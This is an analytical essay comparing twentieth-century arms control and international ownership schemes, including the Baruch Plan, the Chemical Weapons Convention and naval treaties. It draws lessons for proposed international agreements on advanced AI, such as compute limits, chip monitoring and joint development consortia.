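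Arms control has the best prospects with weapons that are easy to recognise and have few uses, such as long-range missiles after 1970. It has the worst prospects in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology is both hard to recognise and widespread. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans could not find a safe way to prove that they would use the Shuttle only peacefully.

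Governments can often manage either problem when it arises alone. They can admit inspectors to a narrow industry, or use their own intelligence services to watch a weapon that is widespread but easy to recognise. In 1967, for example, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but did not expect them to learn much about the rest of West Germany's defences.

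Vaynman and Volpe apply this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which they divide by period, making 29 episodes. They rate the weapons most relevant to the plans of the 1920s to 1940s as follows.

| Technology and period | Easy to tell apart from civilian uses? | Range of military uses | Range of civilian uses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, 1869–2020 | Yes | Wide | Wide | Limits that states checked through their own intelligence |
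| Machine-guns, 1885–2020 | Yes | Wide | Narrow | Limits that states checked through their own intelligence |
| Aeroplanes, 1903–2020 | Yes | Wide | Wide | Limits with national intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Biological weapons, 1915–1953 | No | Narrow | Narrow | A narrow agreement, the ban on use |
| Biological weapons, 1953–2020 | No | Narrow | Wide | A ban without verification |
| Chemical weapons, 1850–2020 | No | Narrow | Wide | A ban with intrusive inspection |
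| Nuclear technology, 1945–2020 | No | Narrow | Narrow | A treaty with intrusive inspection |

The authors rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. A result this favorable is a reason to examine the ratings closely, since the same people judged both the technologies and the outcomes.

Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have the same ratings, but governments inspect chemical plants and have never agreed to inspect biological laboratories. The two ratings alone do not explain why Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the manageable cases. The difference may be quantity, since armies need poison gas by the tonne, while a small culture of bacteria can quickly grow into a large one.

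Aircraft are a more serious problem for the theory. The authors rate military aeroplanes as easy to tell from civil ones for the whole period since 1903. That is fair for a modern bomber, but the French government in 1932 based its whole plan on the fear that large airliners could become bombers. Coe and Vaynman quote British and American officials who also saw no firm line between civil and military aviation. (Vaynman is an author of both studies.) If aeroplanes were rated as hard to tell apart in the 1930s, they would fall into the dead zone, and the theory would correctly predict the failure of the Disarmament Conference to limit them. The theory would survive the change, but a technology's rating can depend heavily on the date at which someone judges it.

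Vaynman and Volpe exclude the means of production, so their study does not cover coal mines or steelworks. By their definitions, steel belongs deep in the dead zone, because it goes into both tanks and tractors and every industry uses it. Yet the Ruhr Authority controlled it through occupation, and the European Coal and Steel Community later did so through economic integration. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that they hold such political conditions constant, but in these two cases those conditions made control possible despite the technology.

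Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the rockets themselves. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, and its space rockets were larger and stood on well-known launch pads. American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart in a 1971 estimate. The satellites and the rockets changed in the same decade, and both changes made monitoring easier, so SALT alone cannot show which mattered more.

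### Gray's objection

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought that work on monitoring missed the main difficulty. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), he argued that states arm against each other because of political conflict, and that the same conflict keeps them from agreeing on limits that matter. Once the conflict fades, they can agree easily but no longer need to. *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), Gray's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, compares modern rules against the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles to the Roman emperor Marcian's decree of 455 forbidding arms sales to the barbarians. In his view, politics and greed soon weakened that kind of control and still do.

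Gray helped found the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute whose writers have continued his argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it, and that these opposed aims rule out a meaningful agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that American governments become attached to the process of arms control, and that they respond slowly to violations and keep observing agreements the other side has abandoned.

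Many agreements since 1922 fit this pattern, from naval limits to bans on germ weapons and gas. The superpowers did not agree to cut their deployed long-range nuclear weapons by 30 to 40 per cent until 1991, when the Cold War was over.

But Gray's objection can become impossible to test if every success is taken to show that the agreement was unnecessary and every failure that it was hopeless. A fairer test is whether rivals gave up weapons they were building or had definite plans to build. The Washington treaty meets this test, because the United States, Britain and Japan stopped work on capital ships already under construction. SALT meets it to a lesser extent, since it limited two states that still regarded each other as enemies.

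Coe and Vaynman think political conflict does not rule out an agreement if monitoring is good enough, because a state that would see cheating at once does not need to trust its rival. Their argument is weakest on punishment. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, asked what governments would do after they caught a violator, and few treaties have contained a convincing answer. Inspectors in Syria documented a false declaration for years without being able to make the government correct it.

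*Arms Control and Arms Race* gives the other reply, that negotiations can change the politics that Gray takes as fixed. Governments learn about each other and may find that they had exaggerated the threat. Something like this probably happened between France and West Germany in the 1950s, though both were already allies of the United States. It was much less likely to work with Germany after 1933. The article concedes that arms control with an irredeemably aggressive state is folly, but argues that many cases are less clear and that negotiating may help to show what kind of state the other side is.

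### Do treaties restrain states?

Statistical studies of treaties have a problem similar to Gray's objection, because states choose which treaties to join. If those that never wanted a weapon are the first to renounce it, a treaty can have perfect compliance and no effect. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high rates of compliance often show only that governments sign agreements that require little of them.

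Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They accounted for how ready each state was to commit to treaties in general, and still found that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty restrains its members, but the correction may be incomplete because a government's private interest in the bomb is hard to measure.

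James Morrow's 2007 study of how states observed the laws of war in the twentieth century is the most relevant work on bans on use. He found that armies tended to treat their enemies as their enemies treated them, and that this pattern was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. His finding fits the history of the Geneva Protocol, which did little to protect Ethiopia, which could not retaliate.

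Naval limits and schemes for inspecting arms factories are too few to analyze statistically, so the alternative is to compare what governments built with what they had planned. By that measure, the Washington and London treaties had a real but narrow effect. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade but kept arming in other ways.

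## Why some weapons drew plans for international ownership and others did not

The table lists the main schemes, starting with those that would have given an international body something to own or run. "Step" is how far each one got: 1 for a private scheme, 2 for an internal government paper, 3 for an official proposal and 4 for a treaty in force.

| Scheme | Step | Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | Does control reach civilian industry? | What may inspectors do? | Can a veto block enforcement? | Who is bound? |
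|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy: Acheson-Lilienthal Report, 1946 | 2 | International authority | Yes | Survey, visit, ask a court for access | Left open | All, by stages |
| Atomic energy: Baruch Plan, 1946 | 3 | International authority, by ownership or management | Yes | Enter and leave freely | No | All, by stages |
| Aircraft: French proposals, 1932 | 3 | League and international bodies, for the largest aircraft | Yes | Watch medium bombers | Left open at first | All parties |
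| Airliners: Australia and New Zealand, 1944 | 3 | International body | Yes | No arms inspection | Not settled | All parties |
| Air force: Soviet suggestion, 1944 | 3 | United Nations, alongside national forces | No | Not specified | Not settled | All members |
| Aircraft: World Airways, 1935 | 1 | International corporation | Yes | Not specified | No | Participating states |
| Air force with atomic bombs: Stassen, 1945 | 1 | Security Council | Not directly | Look for secret atomic work | Unclear | All |
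| Chemical industry: Turkish proposal, 1932 | 3 | "Internationalized", without details | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| European Defence Community, 1952 | 3 (signed) | Joint institutions, for most forces | In part | Check arms firms | No | Six states |
| Ruhr Authority, 1949 | 4 | Existing owners; the Authority divides output | Yes | Examine records and plants | No | Germany |
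| Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | 4 | States and firms, under common rules | Yes | Check companies' information | No | Six states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 4 | Nobody may hold the weapons; plants stay national or private | Yes | Visit declared plants, and any site on demand | Only in the Security Council | All parties |
| German disarmament: Byrnes draft, 1946 | 3 | Germany may have no arms | Only to stop arms production | Check that Germany stays disarmed | Yes | Germany |
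| Western European Union, 1954 | 4 | States and firms | No | Count stocks, visit factories | No | Seven states, unequally |
| Arms factories: draft of 1935 | 3 | States and licensed firms | In part | Visit every country yearly | Not over inquiries | All parties |
| Aircraft: British draft, 1933 | 3 | States and airlines | Yes | Examine any civil aircraft | Not over inquiries | All parties, unequally |
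| Gas: British draft, 1933 | 3 | States and firms | On paper | Investigate attacks | Left open | All parties |
| Conventional arms: American paper, 1947 | 2 | States | Left to the treaty | Enter and check reports | Yes, but others are then released | All parties |
| Conventional arms: French census, 1949 | 3 | States | No | Verify figures | It can stop the plan from starting | All members |
| Conventional arms: Soviet proposals, 1947–1949 | 3 | States | In outline | Supervise cuts, by unspecified means | Yes | Mainly the five powers |
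| Germ weapons: American outline, 1952 | 3 | States, until they dismantle their plants | Yes | Verify disclosures | Left open | All parties |
| Atomic weapons: Soviet draft, 1946 | 3 | States | Not until 1947 | Not specified until 1947 | Yes | All |
| Germ weapons: Bush's letter, 1944 | 2 | States and laboratories | Through shared research | None | No enforcing body | All invited |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 4 | Nobody may hold the weapons | Through national law | None | Yes | All parties |
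| Air contingents: UN Charter, 1945 | 4 | States | No | None | Yes | All members |
| Warships: naval treaties, 1922–1936 | 4 | States | Hardly | None | No enforcing body | Five powers, unequally |
| Gas: Geneva Protocol, 1925 | 4 | States | No | None | No enforcing body | Parties, towards one another |

The first nine schemes all involve international ownership or management, and none came into force. Seven concern aircraft or atomic energy, and the other two are the European army of 1952 and the sketchy Turkish proposal. Participants and historians have attributed the attention to aircraft and atomic energy to the materials they need, the fear they caused, the politics of the time, national interest, and the passing of ideas from one field to the other.

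### Scarce materials

The American consultants of 1946 thought physics had made atomic energy unusually easy to put under international ownership. As far as they knew, only the lightest and heaviest atomic nuclei could release energy on a large scale. The light ones needed temperatures like those inside the sun, which left uranium as the only practical starting point. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) that guarding against misuse would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron". In its first report, in December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission agreed that uranium and thorium "play a unique role".

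Gas and germ weapons support this explanation. Mustard gas could be made from ordinary alcohol, so an authority seeking to control it at the source would have had to start by controlling the world's distilleries. Any competent laboratory could obtain bacteria.

A weapon could draw a plan for international ownership without a bottleneck in its production, and a bottleneck did not always lead to such a plan. Aircraft required no scarce material, but France still proposed international ownership of finished aircraft, leaving the factories in national hands. Only a few yards could build battleships, yet nobody proposed international ownership of those yards, because governments could already count one another's ships.

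Scarcity also made a national monopoly look possible. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and its allies bought ore, controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. Zaidi and Dafoe report this figure and one of 65 per cent for thorium supplies. Because a monopoly looked possible, scarcity alone cannot explain why the United States offered to share control.

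The consultants did not expect the bottleneck to last forever, and wanted arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two". By 1950 the U.S. State Department was considering a method of generating neutrons electrically, which might make bomb material from thorium without natural uranium. It also expected that thermonuclear weapons, if they worked, would add tritium to the list of dangerous materials.

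The consultants also observed that uranium and thorium had "only restricted commercial significance" in 1946. An authority could therefore take them over without disrupting much existing business. This observation helps more in explaining the plans for aircraft, because European airlines in 1932 were also small and most lived on subsidies. In both cases governments expected peaceful uses too valuable to ban, feared that states could turn civilian equipment to war, and faced an industry small enough to take over. Battleships had no peaceful version worth saving, and the chemical industry and medicine were already far too large for an international body to own.

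This combination fits the cases in the table better than scarcity does. By 1944 the war had greatly enlarged the American aircraft industry, and the Chicago conference rejected international ownership of airlines early on. But such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results, and only a case outside the table could test it properly.

### Fear of destruction

David Lilienthal, who had chaired the consultants, later gave a simpler explanation. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, he said the bomb had seemed so colossal that people thought the answer to it had to be equally sweeping. "Our obsession with the Atom drove us to seek a Grand Solution", he said, as quoted in Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order*. By then Lilienthal thought the search had been a mistake.

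The air plans of the 1930s support Lilienthal's account. Anthony Eden told the Disarmament Conference in February 1933 that air development would bring "stark tragedy in its train" unless governments regulated it, according to the Press Association. Holman finds that British enthusiasm for an international air force rose and fell with faith in international institutions and fear of a knock-out blow from the air. *Technological Internationalism and World Order* also traces the British proposals to national enthusiasm for aviation, so fear was not the only motive.

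Germ weapons are the main evidence against this explanation. The United Nations put them in the same class as atomic bombs, and its Secretary-General thought some of them were probably as deadly, but no government proposed international ownership of the means of making them. Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do, while nobody knew how well germ weapons would work. That does not easily explain the difference, because the French plan dates from 1932, before any air force had carried out the kind of attack that people feared.

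Bombers are almost as hard to explain. By 1945 they had destroyed large parts of dozens of German and Japanese cities, so the danger was no longer speculative, yet no government asked the Commission for Conventional Armaments to put them under international ownership. Holman points out that the war also showed that aircraft could not win alone. Donald Bennett, who had commanded the Royal Air Force's pathfinder squadrons, published a plan in 1945 for an "International Law Force" that gave air power no special place. People had probably also shifted much of their fear of bombers to the atomic bomb.

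Governments may have needed to fear a weapon before they would consider anything as drastic as international ownership, but fear does not explain why they considered it for some frightening weapons but not for others.

### The political moment

Zaidi and Dafoe think several conditions besides the fear of atomic war helped the Acheson-Lilienthal Report gain support: a recent war that had discredited ordinary politics, new institutions such as the United Nations and the Bretton Woods monetary system, and a campaign by atomic scientists. Henry Stimson's timing may have mattered too. He argued for international control in Cabinet in September 1945, just before he retired as Secretary of War, when he had little to lose by it.

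Other schemes of the late 1940s fit this account, including the Ruhr Authority and Byrnes's treaty to disarm Germany. But diplomats at the United Nations drew up no plans for international ownership of gas or germ weapons, even though the resolution of January 1946 covered them in the same clause as atomic weapons. The mood of 1946 can explain why governments discussed radical ideas, but not which weapons they applied them to.

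The French plan came fourteen years after a world war, when the League was twelve years old. Holman describes 1932 as a favourable moment for other reasons, such as calmer relations since the Locarno treaties of 1925, an economic crisis that held down military budgets, and the Disarmament Conference. But if a peacetime slump is as favourable a moment as the aftermath of a war, almost every year between 1919 and 1950 would qualify.

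Of the factors in this account, only the advice of organised scientists might explain why some weapons drew plans for international ownership and others did not. American physicists campaigned for atomic control, and Oppenheimer helped write a detailed plan. But the American scientists who raised germ warfare at the United Nations in 1947 doubted that an international authority could control it.

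However, plans for international ownership of aircraft emerged without any comparable scientists' movement. Zaidi (2021) argues in *A Blessing in Disguise* that even for atomic energy, scientists' associations mattered less in Britain than older bodies such as the New Commonwealth Society and the United Nations Association. Scientists' support could also disappear quickly. By mid-1947, Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the atomic talks.

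### National interest and propaganda

On 29 October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was meant to preserve the American atomic monopoly. He warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Some of the plan's American supporters had motives similar to those he alleged. Zaidi and Dafoe describe officials who thought the plan conceded as much as the United States safely could, and who expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

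This explains much about Baruch's penalties and the order of his stages, but less about ownership. A government that cared only about its monopoly could have kept its secrets and gone on buying ore. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable ban the United States and its allies needed "exclusive supremacy in the field". Baruch, who was more hawkish than the consultants, weakened their proposals for ownership.

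In aviation, by contrast, weaker countries had an incentive to support international control. The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944) remarked that Australia and New Zealand were weak in air power and had most to gain from central control. Labour's plan would have protected British airlines from American competition. But the United States held the atomic monopoly when it proposed an international authority, and France had a large air force when it offered to give up its heaviest bombers. If both strong and weak countries propose international ownership, relative strength does not predict which countries will do so. One can always find a motive afterwards, because a strong country may want to preserve its lead and a weak one may want to remove another country's lead.

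Many of the governments that made these offers hoped to look good in public. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, is quoted by Davies as saying it was "not very material" whether other nations believed the case his delegation would make at Geneva in 1932, as long as it reached the British public. The French plan looked hopeless from the start. Time magazine called it "damned and doomed", like the earlier proposals of Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister.

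Propaganda can explain why governments made offers they expected others to refuse, but not why a few of those offers involved international ownership. A government that only wants approval can propose something much simpler than an international airline with an assembly, a council and a managing committee. Litvinov's call for complete disarmament in 1927 involved no international ownership, and Molotov's successors at the United Nations asked for a cut of one third.

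### Zaidi's continuity thesis

Zaidi argues that the aeroplane and bombing "laid the foundation for internationalist responses to the atomic bomb". In his account, British writers such as Philip Noel Baker and David Davies began in the 1920s to see weapons as products of modern science, and disarmament as work for experts. His chapter *Controlling Scientific War* (2021) explains that they settled on aircraft because Britain seemed to be policing large parts of its empire cheaply from the air, which made aircraft look like the only weapon that could give an international organisation real force.

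These writers wanted experts in an international body to develop aviation, keep it peaceful and use it against aggressors, rather than ban it. Zaidi calls this outlook "technological internationalism". In an essay for Cambridge University Press, he writes that atomic energy replaced aviation in internationalist campaigns after August 1945.

Many of the people who campaigned for an international air force also campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi follows two Americans, James Shotwell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the campaigner Clark Eichelberger, from wartime plans for such a force to work on atomic control. The New Commonwealth Society took up atomic energy as well. Harold Stassen combined the two causes by proposing to give atomic bombs to a United Nations air force.

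Most histories, as Zaidi acknowledges, treat the atomic campaign as the work of scientists responding to the bomb. That view is easier to defend for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report than for the wider public campaign. The report argued from geology and engineering, and compared rivalry over uranium to rivalry over oil. It proposed international ownership because its consultants judged inspection inadequate, a conclusion they could have reached even if nobody had proposed a League air force.

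Their Authority also had a different purpose. The League would have used its bombers to punish aggressors, while the Authority would only have given warning and left the fighting to states.

American officials had other models. In October 1944 Vannevar Bush tried out his ideas about international control by applying them to germ weapons. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned dams and power stations and developed a whole region. The Authority was probably a closer model than any airline for a body that would build plants as well as police them. The air and atomic schemes may also belong to a broader tradition. E-International Relations describes Jens Steffek's history of "technocratic internationalism", the hope that international bodies could bridge political divisions by concentrating on technical questions.

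Zaidi gives strong evidence that the earlier air schemes influenced the people who campaigned for atomic control, above all in Britain. Showing that they also influenced the people who designed it would require more direct evidence, such as a paper in which the consultants discussed them. Their influence also doesn't explain why campaigners did not apply the same ideas to gas and germs. The size and spread of the industries behind those weapons seem to explain that better.

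### What so few cases can prove

Only three substantial official proposals would have taken a technology largely out of national hands worldwide: the French proposal of 1932, the Australian and New Zealand proposal of 1944, and Baruch's. With so few cases, several of the five explanations are bound to fit.

The French plan shows that governments could propose international ownership without a scarce material, a new world organisation or a scientists' movement. A single case cannot rule out that each of these made such proposals more likely. Testing that would require many more independent cases. If Zaidi is right, the air and atomic plans were not independent, because people who knew the air plans helped to shape the atomic debate.

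The explanations are also hard to separate within a single case. The bombing of Hiroshima frightened the public and made physicists famous in the same week. The scarcity of uranium helped both those who wanted an international authority and those who wanted an American monopoly.

Zaidi and Dafoe give a similar warning about their own study, which rests on one episode whose outcome a single large shock might have changed. They recommend looking less at the outcome and more at how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions. On that evidence, the technical reasons deserve considerable weight, because the French memorandum and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report both set them out step by step. But people publish the reasons they think will persuade others, and these may differ from their own reasons, as Louis Aubert's private doubts about the French plan show.

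### How the verdict changes with the definitions

Zaidi and Dafoe's claim about the 1940s depends heavily on the dates chosen. If the period began in 1930, the French plan would be a clear counterexample. If it ran to 1952, it would include the European Defence Community, whose treaty six governments signed, though it covered only part of Europe. If it began in August 1945, the claim would be easier to defend because the period would exclude the air proposals of 1944.

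Whether the Australian and New Zealand proposal for international airlines, made at Chicago, counts as a precedent depends on the meaning of "armaments". It does count if the term includes anything a state could readily use for war. Lord Swinton, speaking for Britain at the conference, linked air transport to the prevention of another world war. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Civil Aviation* (1944), he warned that a country with a great fleet of transport planes could launch airborne troops, as Germany had in Holland in 1940, though he was arguing for a strong regulator rather than international ownership. Anyone who excludes airliners because they are civilian has to explain why uranium mines and power reactors should count. The best answer is that a reactor could produce the essential material for a bomb, while a transport plane of 1944 made a poor bomber.

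In 1944 the Soviet Union suggested an international air force. Military aircraft are clearly armaments, but states would have kept their own. The suggestion contradicts the claim if "such proposals" include plans for an international body to own some weapons of a kind, but not if the body must replace national ownership.

The definition of a serious plan matters just as much. If it includes proposals that diplomats never took up, the atomic plans have several rivals from the 1940s, including Bennett's international force and H. G. Wells's 1940 call for a world directorate to control the air. A stricter definition might require that the government making an offer wanted others to accept it. That might exclude even the Baruch Plan, since Zaidi and Dafoe believe the American administration had lost hope of agreement by mid-1946. The people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed in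 it, but it was never official policy. By the stricter definition, the decade may contain no serious plan for international ownership of any weapon, even the atomic bomb.

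## What the record implies for artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in international control. Governments worry about what rivals will do with advanced systems, and some researchers fear that people will lose control of those systems. Recent proposals range from rules on particular weapons to a single world laboratory, and their supporters and critics often cite the atomic plans of 1946. The less famous cases are at least as relevant, and they favour international inspection over international ownership.

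### When a precedent applies

A past case supports a conclusion about a new technology only if the two share whatever produced the result, even if they differ in every other way. Inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention works partly because armies need tonnes of poison and few plants handle the key ingredients in large amounts. The convention is a useful precedent for AI if the most dangerous systems also require large quantities of something at a few sites. Similarly, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a useful warning if one country is again ahead and its rival suspects that the rules would preserve that lead.

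A precedent that was seriously proposed but never adopted shows only that governments could imagine such an arrangement. A treaty that came into force shows that they could also agree on one and run it, but only its later history shows whether it restrained anyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites historical precedents throughout its draft treaty on AI, but warns that a precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective".

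The atomic case is misleading on its own. Both the plan and its outcome were extreme, so a world authority and an arms race look like the only choices. Control also seems to require a scarce material like uranium, although inspectors now visit chemical plants that use common materials. And with only one case, any feature of 1946 can be mistaken for the cause of the failure.

Of 27 main schemes for the international control of weapons between 1922 and 1993, nine would have given an international body something to own or run. None of those nine came into force, while eight of the other eighteen did.

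### The nuclear analogy and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The early works often focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to focus on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control agreements.

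Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and the technology changes faster than international institutions can. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the bomb. Many of the works criticise the idea of an "IAEA for AI" on these grounds and add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

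Some of these objections look weaker when chemical weapons are considered. Like AI, chemistry has uses throughout the economy, and private companies run most of the plants that international inspectors visit. The disagreement about AI's dangers is a more serious obstacle, though governments did not agree on a remedy for atomic weapons even after Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which some strategists have adapted into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which each power could sabotage the other's attempt to dominate through AI. It also provides warnings about what may fail. Finally, it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and Hatz cites work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that explicitly revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

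The warnings depend on AI being more similar to nuclear weapons than Hatz allows. In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject rules that lock in one country's advantage. That conclusion applies to AI only if the lead and the rivalry are similar to those of 1946 in the respects that mattered then. The 43 reviewed works are also a poor guide to how many scholars accept the analogy, because Hatz left out works that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

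*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, enough technical staff to keep up with the field, and benefits that attract members. The agreement would also have to protect secrets and give the leading powers extra weight. The IAEA gives them extra weight by reserving 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology.

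Wasil and colleagues' best evidence that agreements need verification is the Soviet biological programme, which employed more than 50,000 people and stayed secret until defectors described it. Good verification did not protect the New START treaty, however. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues also found that consensus rules could paralyse an agreement, as when Russia blocked updates to the Wassenaar control lists.

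All five arrangements came into force, so the comparison is more useful for designing an agreement than for judging whether governments would accept one. Verification does not always require inspectors, as the naval treaties of the 1920s showed. If new methods are needed, rivals can develop them together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic equipment for monitoring nuclear tests.

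### A draft treaty on advanced AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers artificial superintelligence a threat to human survival. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty they propose would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing systems. They acknowledged in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

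Developers train an AI model by having computer chips perform a huge number of arithmetic operations on data. The draft sets limits on that number:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, had used about three times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve.
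- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

To enforce these limits, the draft requires owners to keep any large group of AI chips at a declared site that inspectors can enter. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

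This reasoning fails if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for a little over four years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 100, and the hidden cluster could do in a week what had once taken it two years.

The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Similar restrictions appeared in two plans that failed, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the treaty for a European Defence Community. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check such a ban, but takes no position on which research it should cover.

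An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and either country could veto decisions by the Council's technical staff. A veto would sometimes strengthen control, because a training run could not start if either country's inspectors refused to approve it. But the Council would also have to agree unanimously before inspectors could search a suspected site, so the United States or China could block a search on its own territory. Scher and colleagues took these searches from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the rule for starting them. The convention lets a search go ahead unless three-quarters of its own council vote to stop it.

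The draft partly makes up for this weakness. Each of the two powers would run its own verification through its intelligence services. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. As a last resort, states could take "protective actions" against a dangerous project, possibly before it succeeded. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also relied on early warning and on states' freedom to act, but such reliance is dangerous when both sides have nuclear weapons.

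The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest historical match to the draft, which would let private owners keep their chips but require them to declare holdings above a set quantity and admit inspectors. One important rule is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It treats any unauthorised development above the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

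### Plans for a joint developer

Other proposals would have governments build advanced AI together. Many are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states jointly fund and run. In July 2024 Euractiv reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI". Unless governments also restricted other developers, such a laboratory would operate alongside national and private ones, just as the international air force that the Soviet delegation suggested in 1944 would have left national air forces in place.

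*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation, an inspection agency and a non-proliferation agreement with a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments to develop the most advanced AI. Gromyko called Baruch's proposed authority an American-controlled trust. That description was disputable because the authority would have been a United Nations body, but China could fairly say much the same about a partnership limited to America and its allies.

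In the strictest version, from 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.) Member states would ban all other advanced AI development but leave narrower systems unrestricted. The proposal is very close to the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority. But Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept their plan and what detailed rules would enforce it, while the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was much more specific about its Authority.

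| Question | Draft treaty, 2025 | Allied partnership, 2025 | Consortium, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or runs the dangerous thing? | States and private firms, in declared sites | An American-led partnership of firms and allied governments | The consortium |
| Does control reach civilian industry? | Yes, including chip factories and some research | Yes, through national regulation | Yes, for advanced AI |
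| What may inspectors do? | Monitor chips, approve training, and search suspected sites if the Council agrees | Check compliance, on the model of the IAEA | Not worked out |
| Can a veto block enforcement? | Yes, but states may still act on their own | Yes, if violations go to the Security Council, as the IAEA's do | Not worked out |
| Are all states bound? | All parties, though two of them govern; others lose access to AI chips | Unequally, if it follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All members |
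| Which past case is closest? | Chemical Weapons Convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acheson-Lilienthal Report |

No government has proposed any of the three, so they are all still at the first step of the scale, private schemes.

### Could chips play the part of uranium?

The American consultants of 1946 based their plan on the scarcity of uranium. The supply of AI chips has a similar bottleneck, in factories instead of mines. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate the special memory they need. China is building its own supply chain.

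In one respect, chips are easier to control than uranium or plutonium. Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but chips usually stay in service for only a few, so a country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind.

In most other respects chips are harder to control. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating computing power, point out that chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as a separate task from checking that known chips are not training a large model. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

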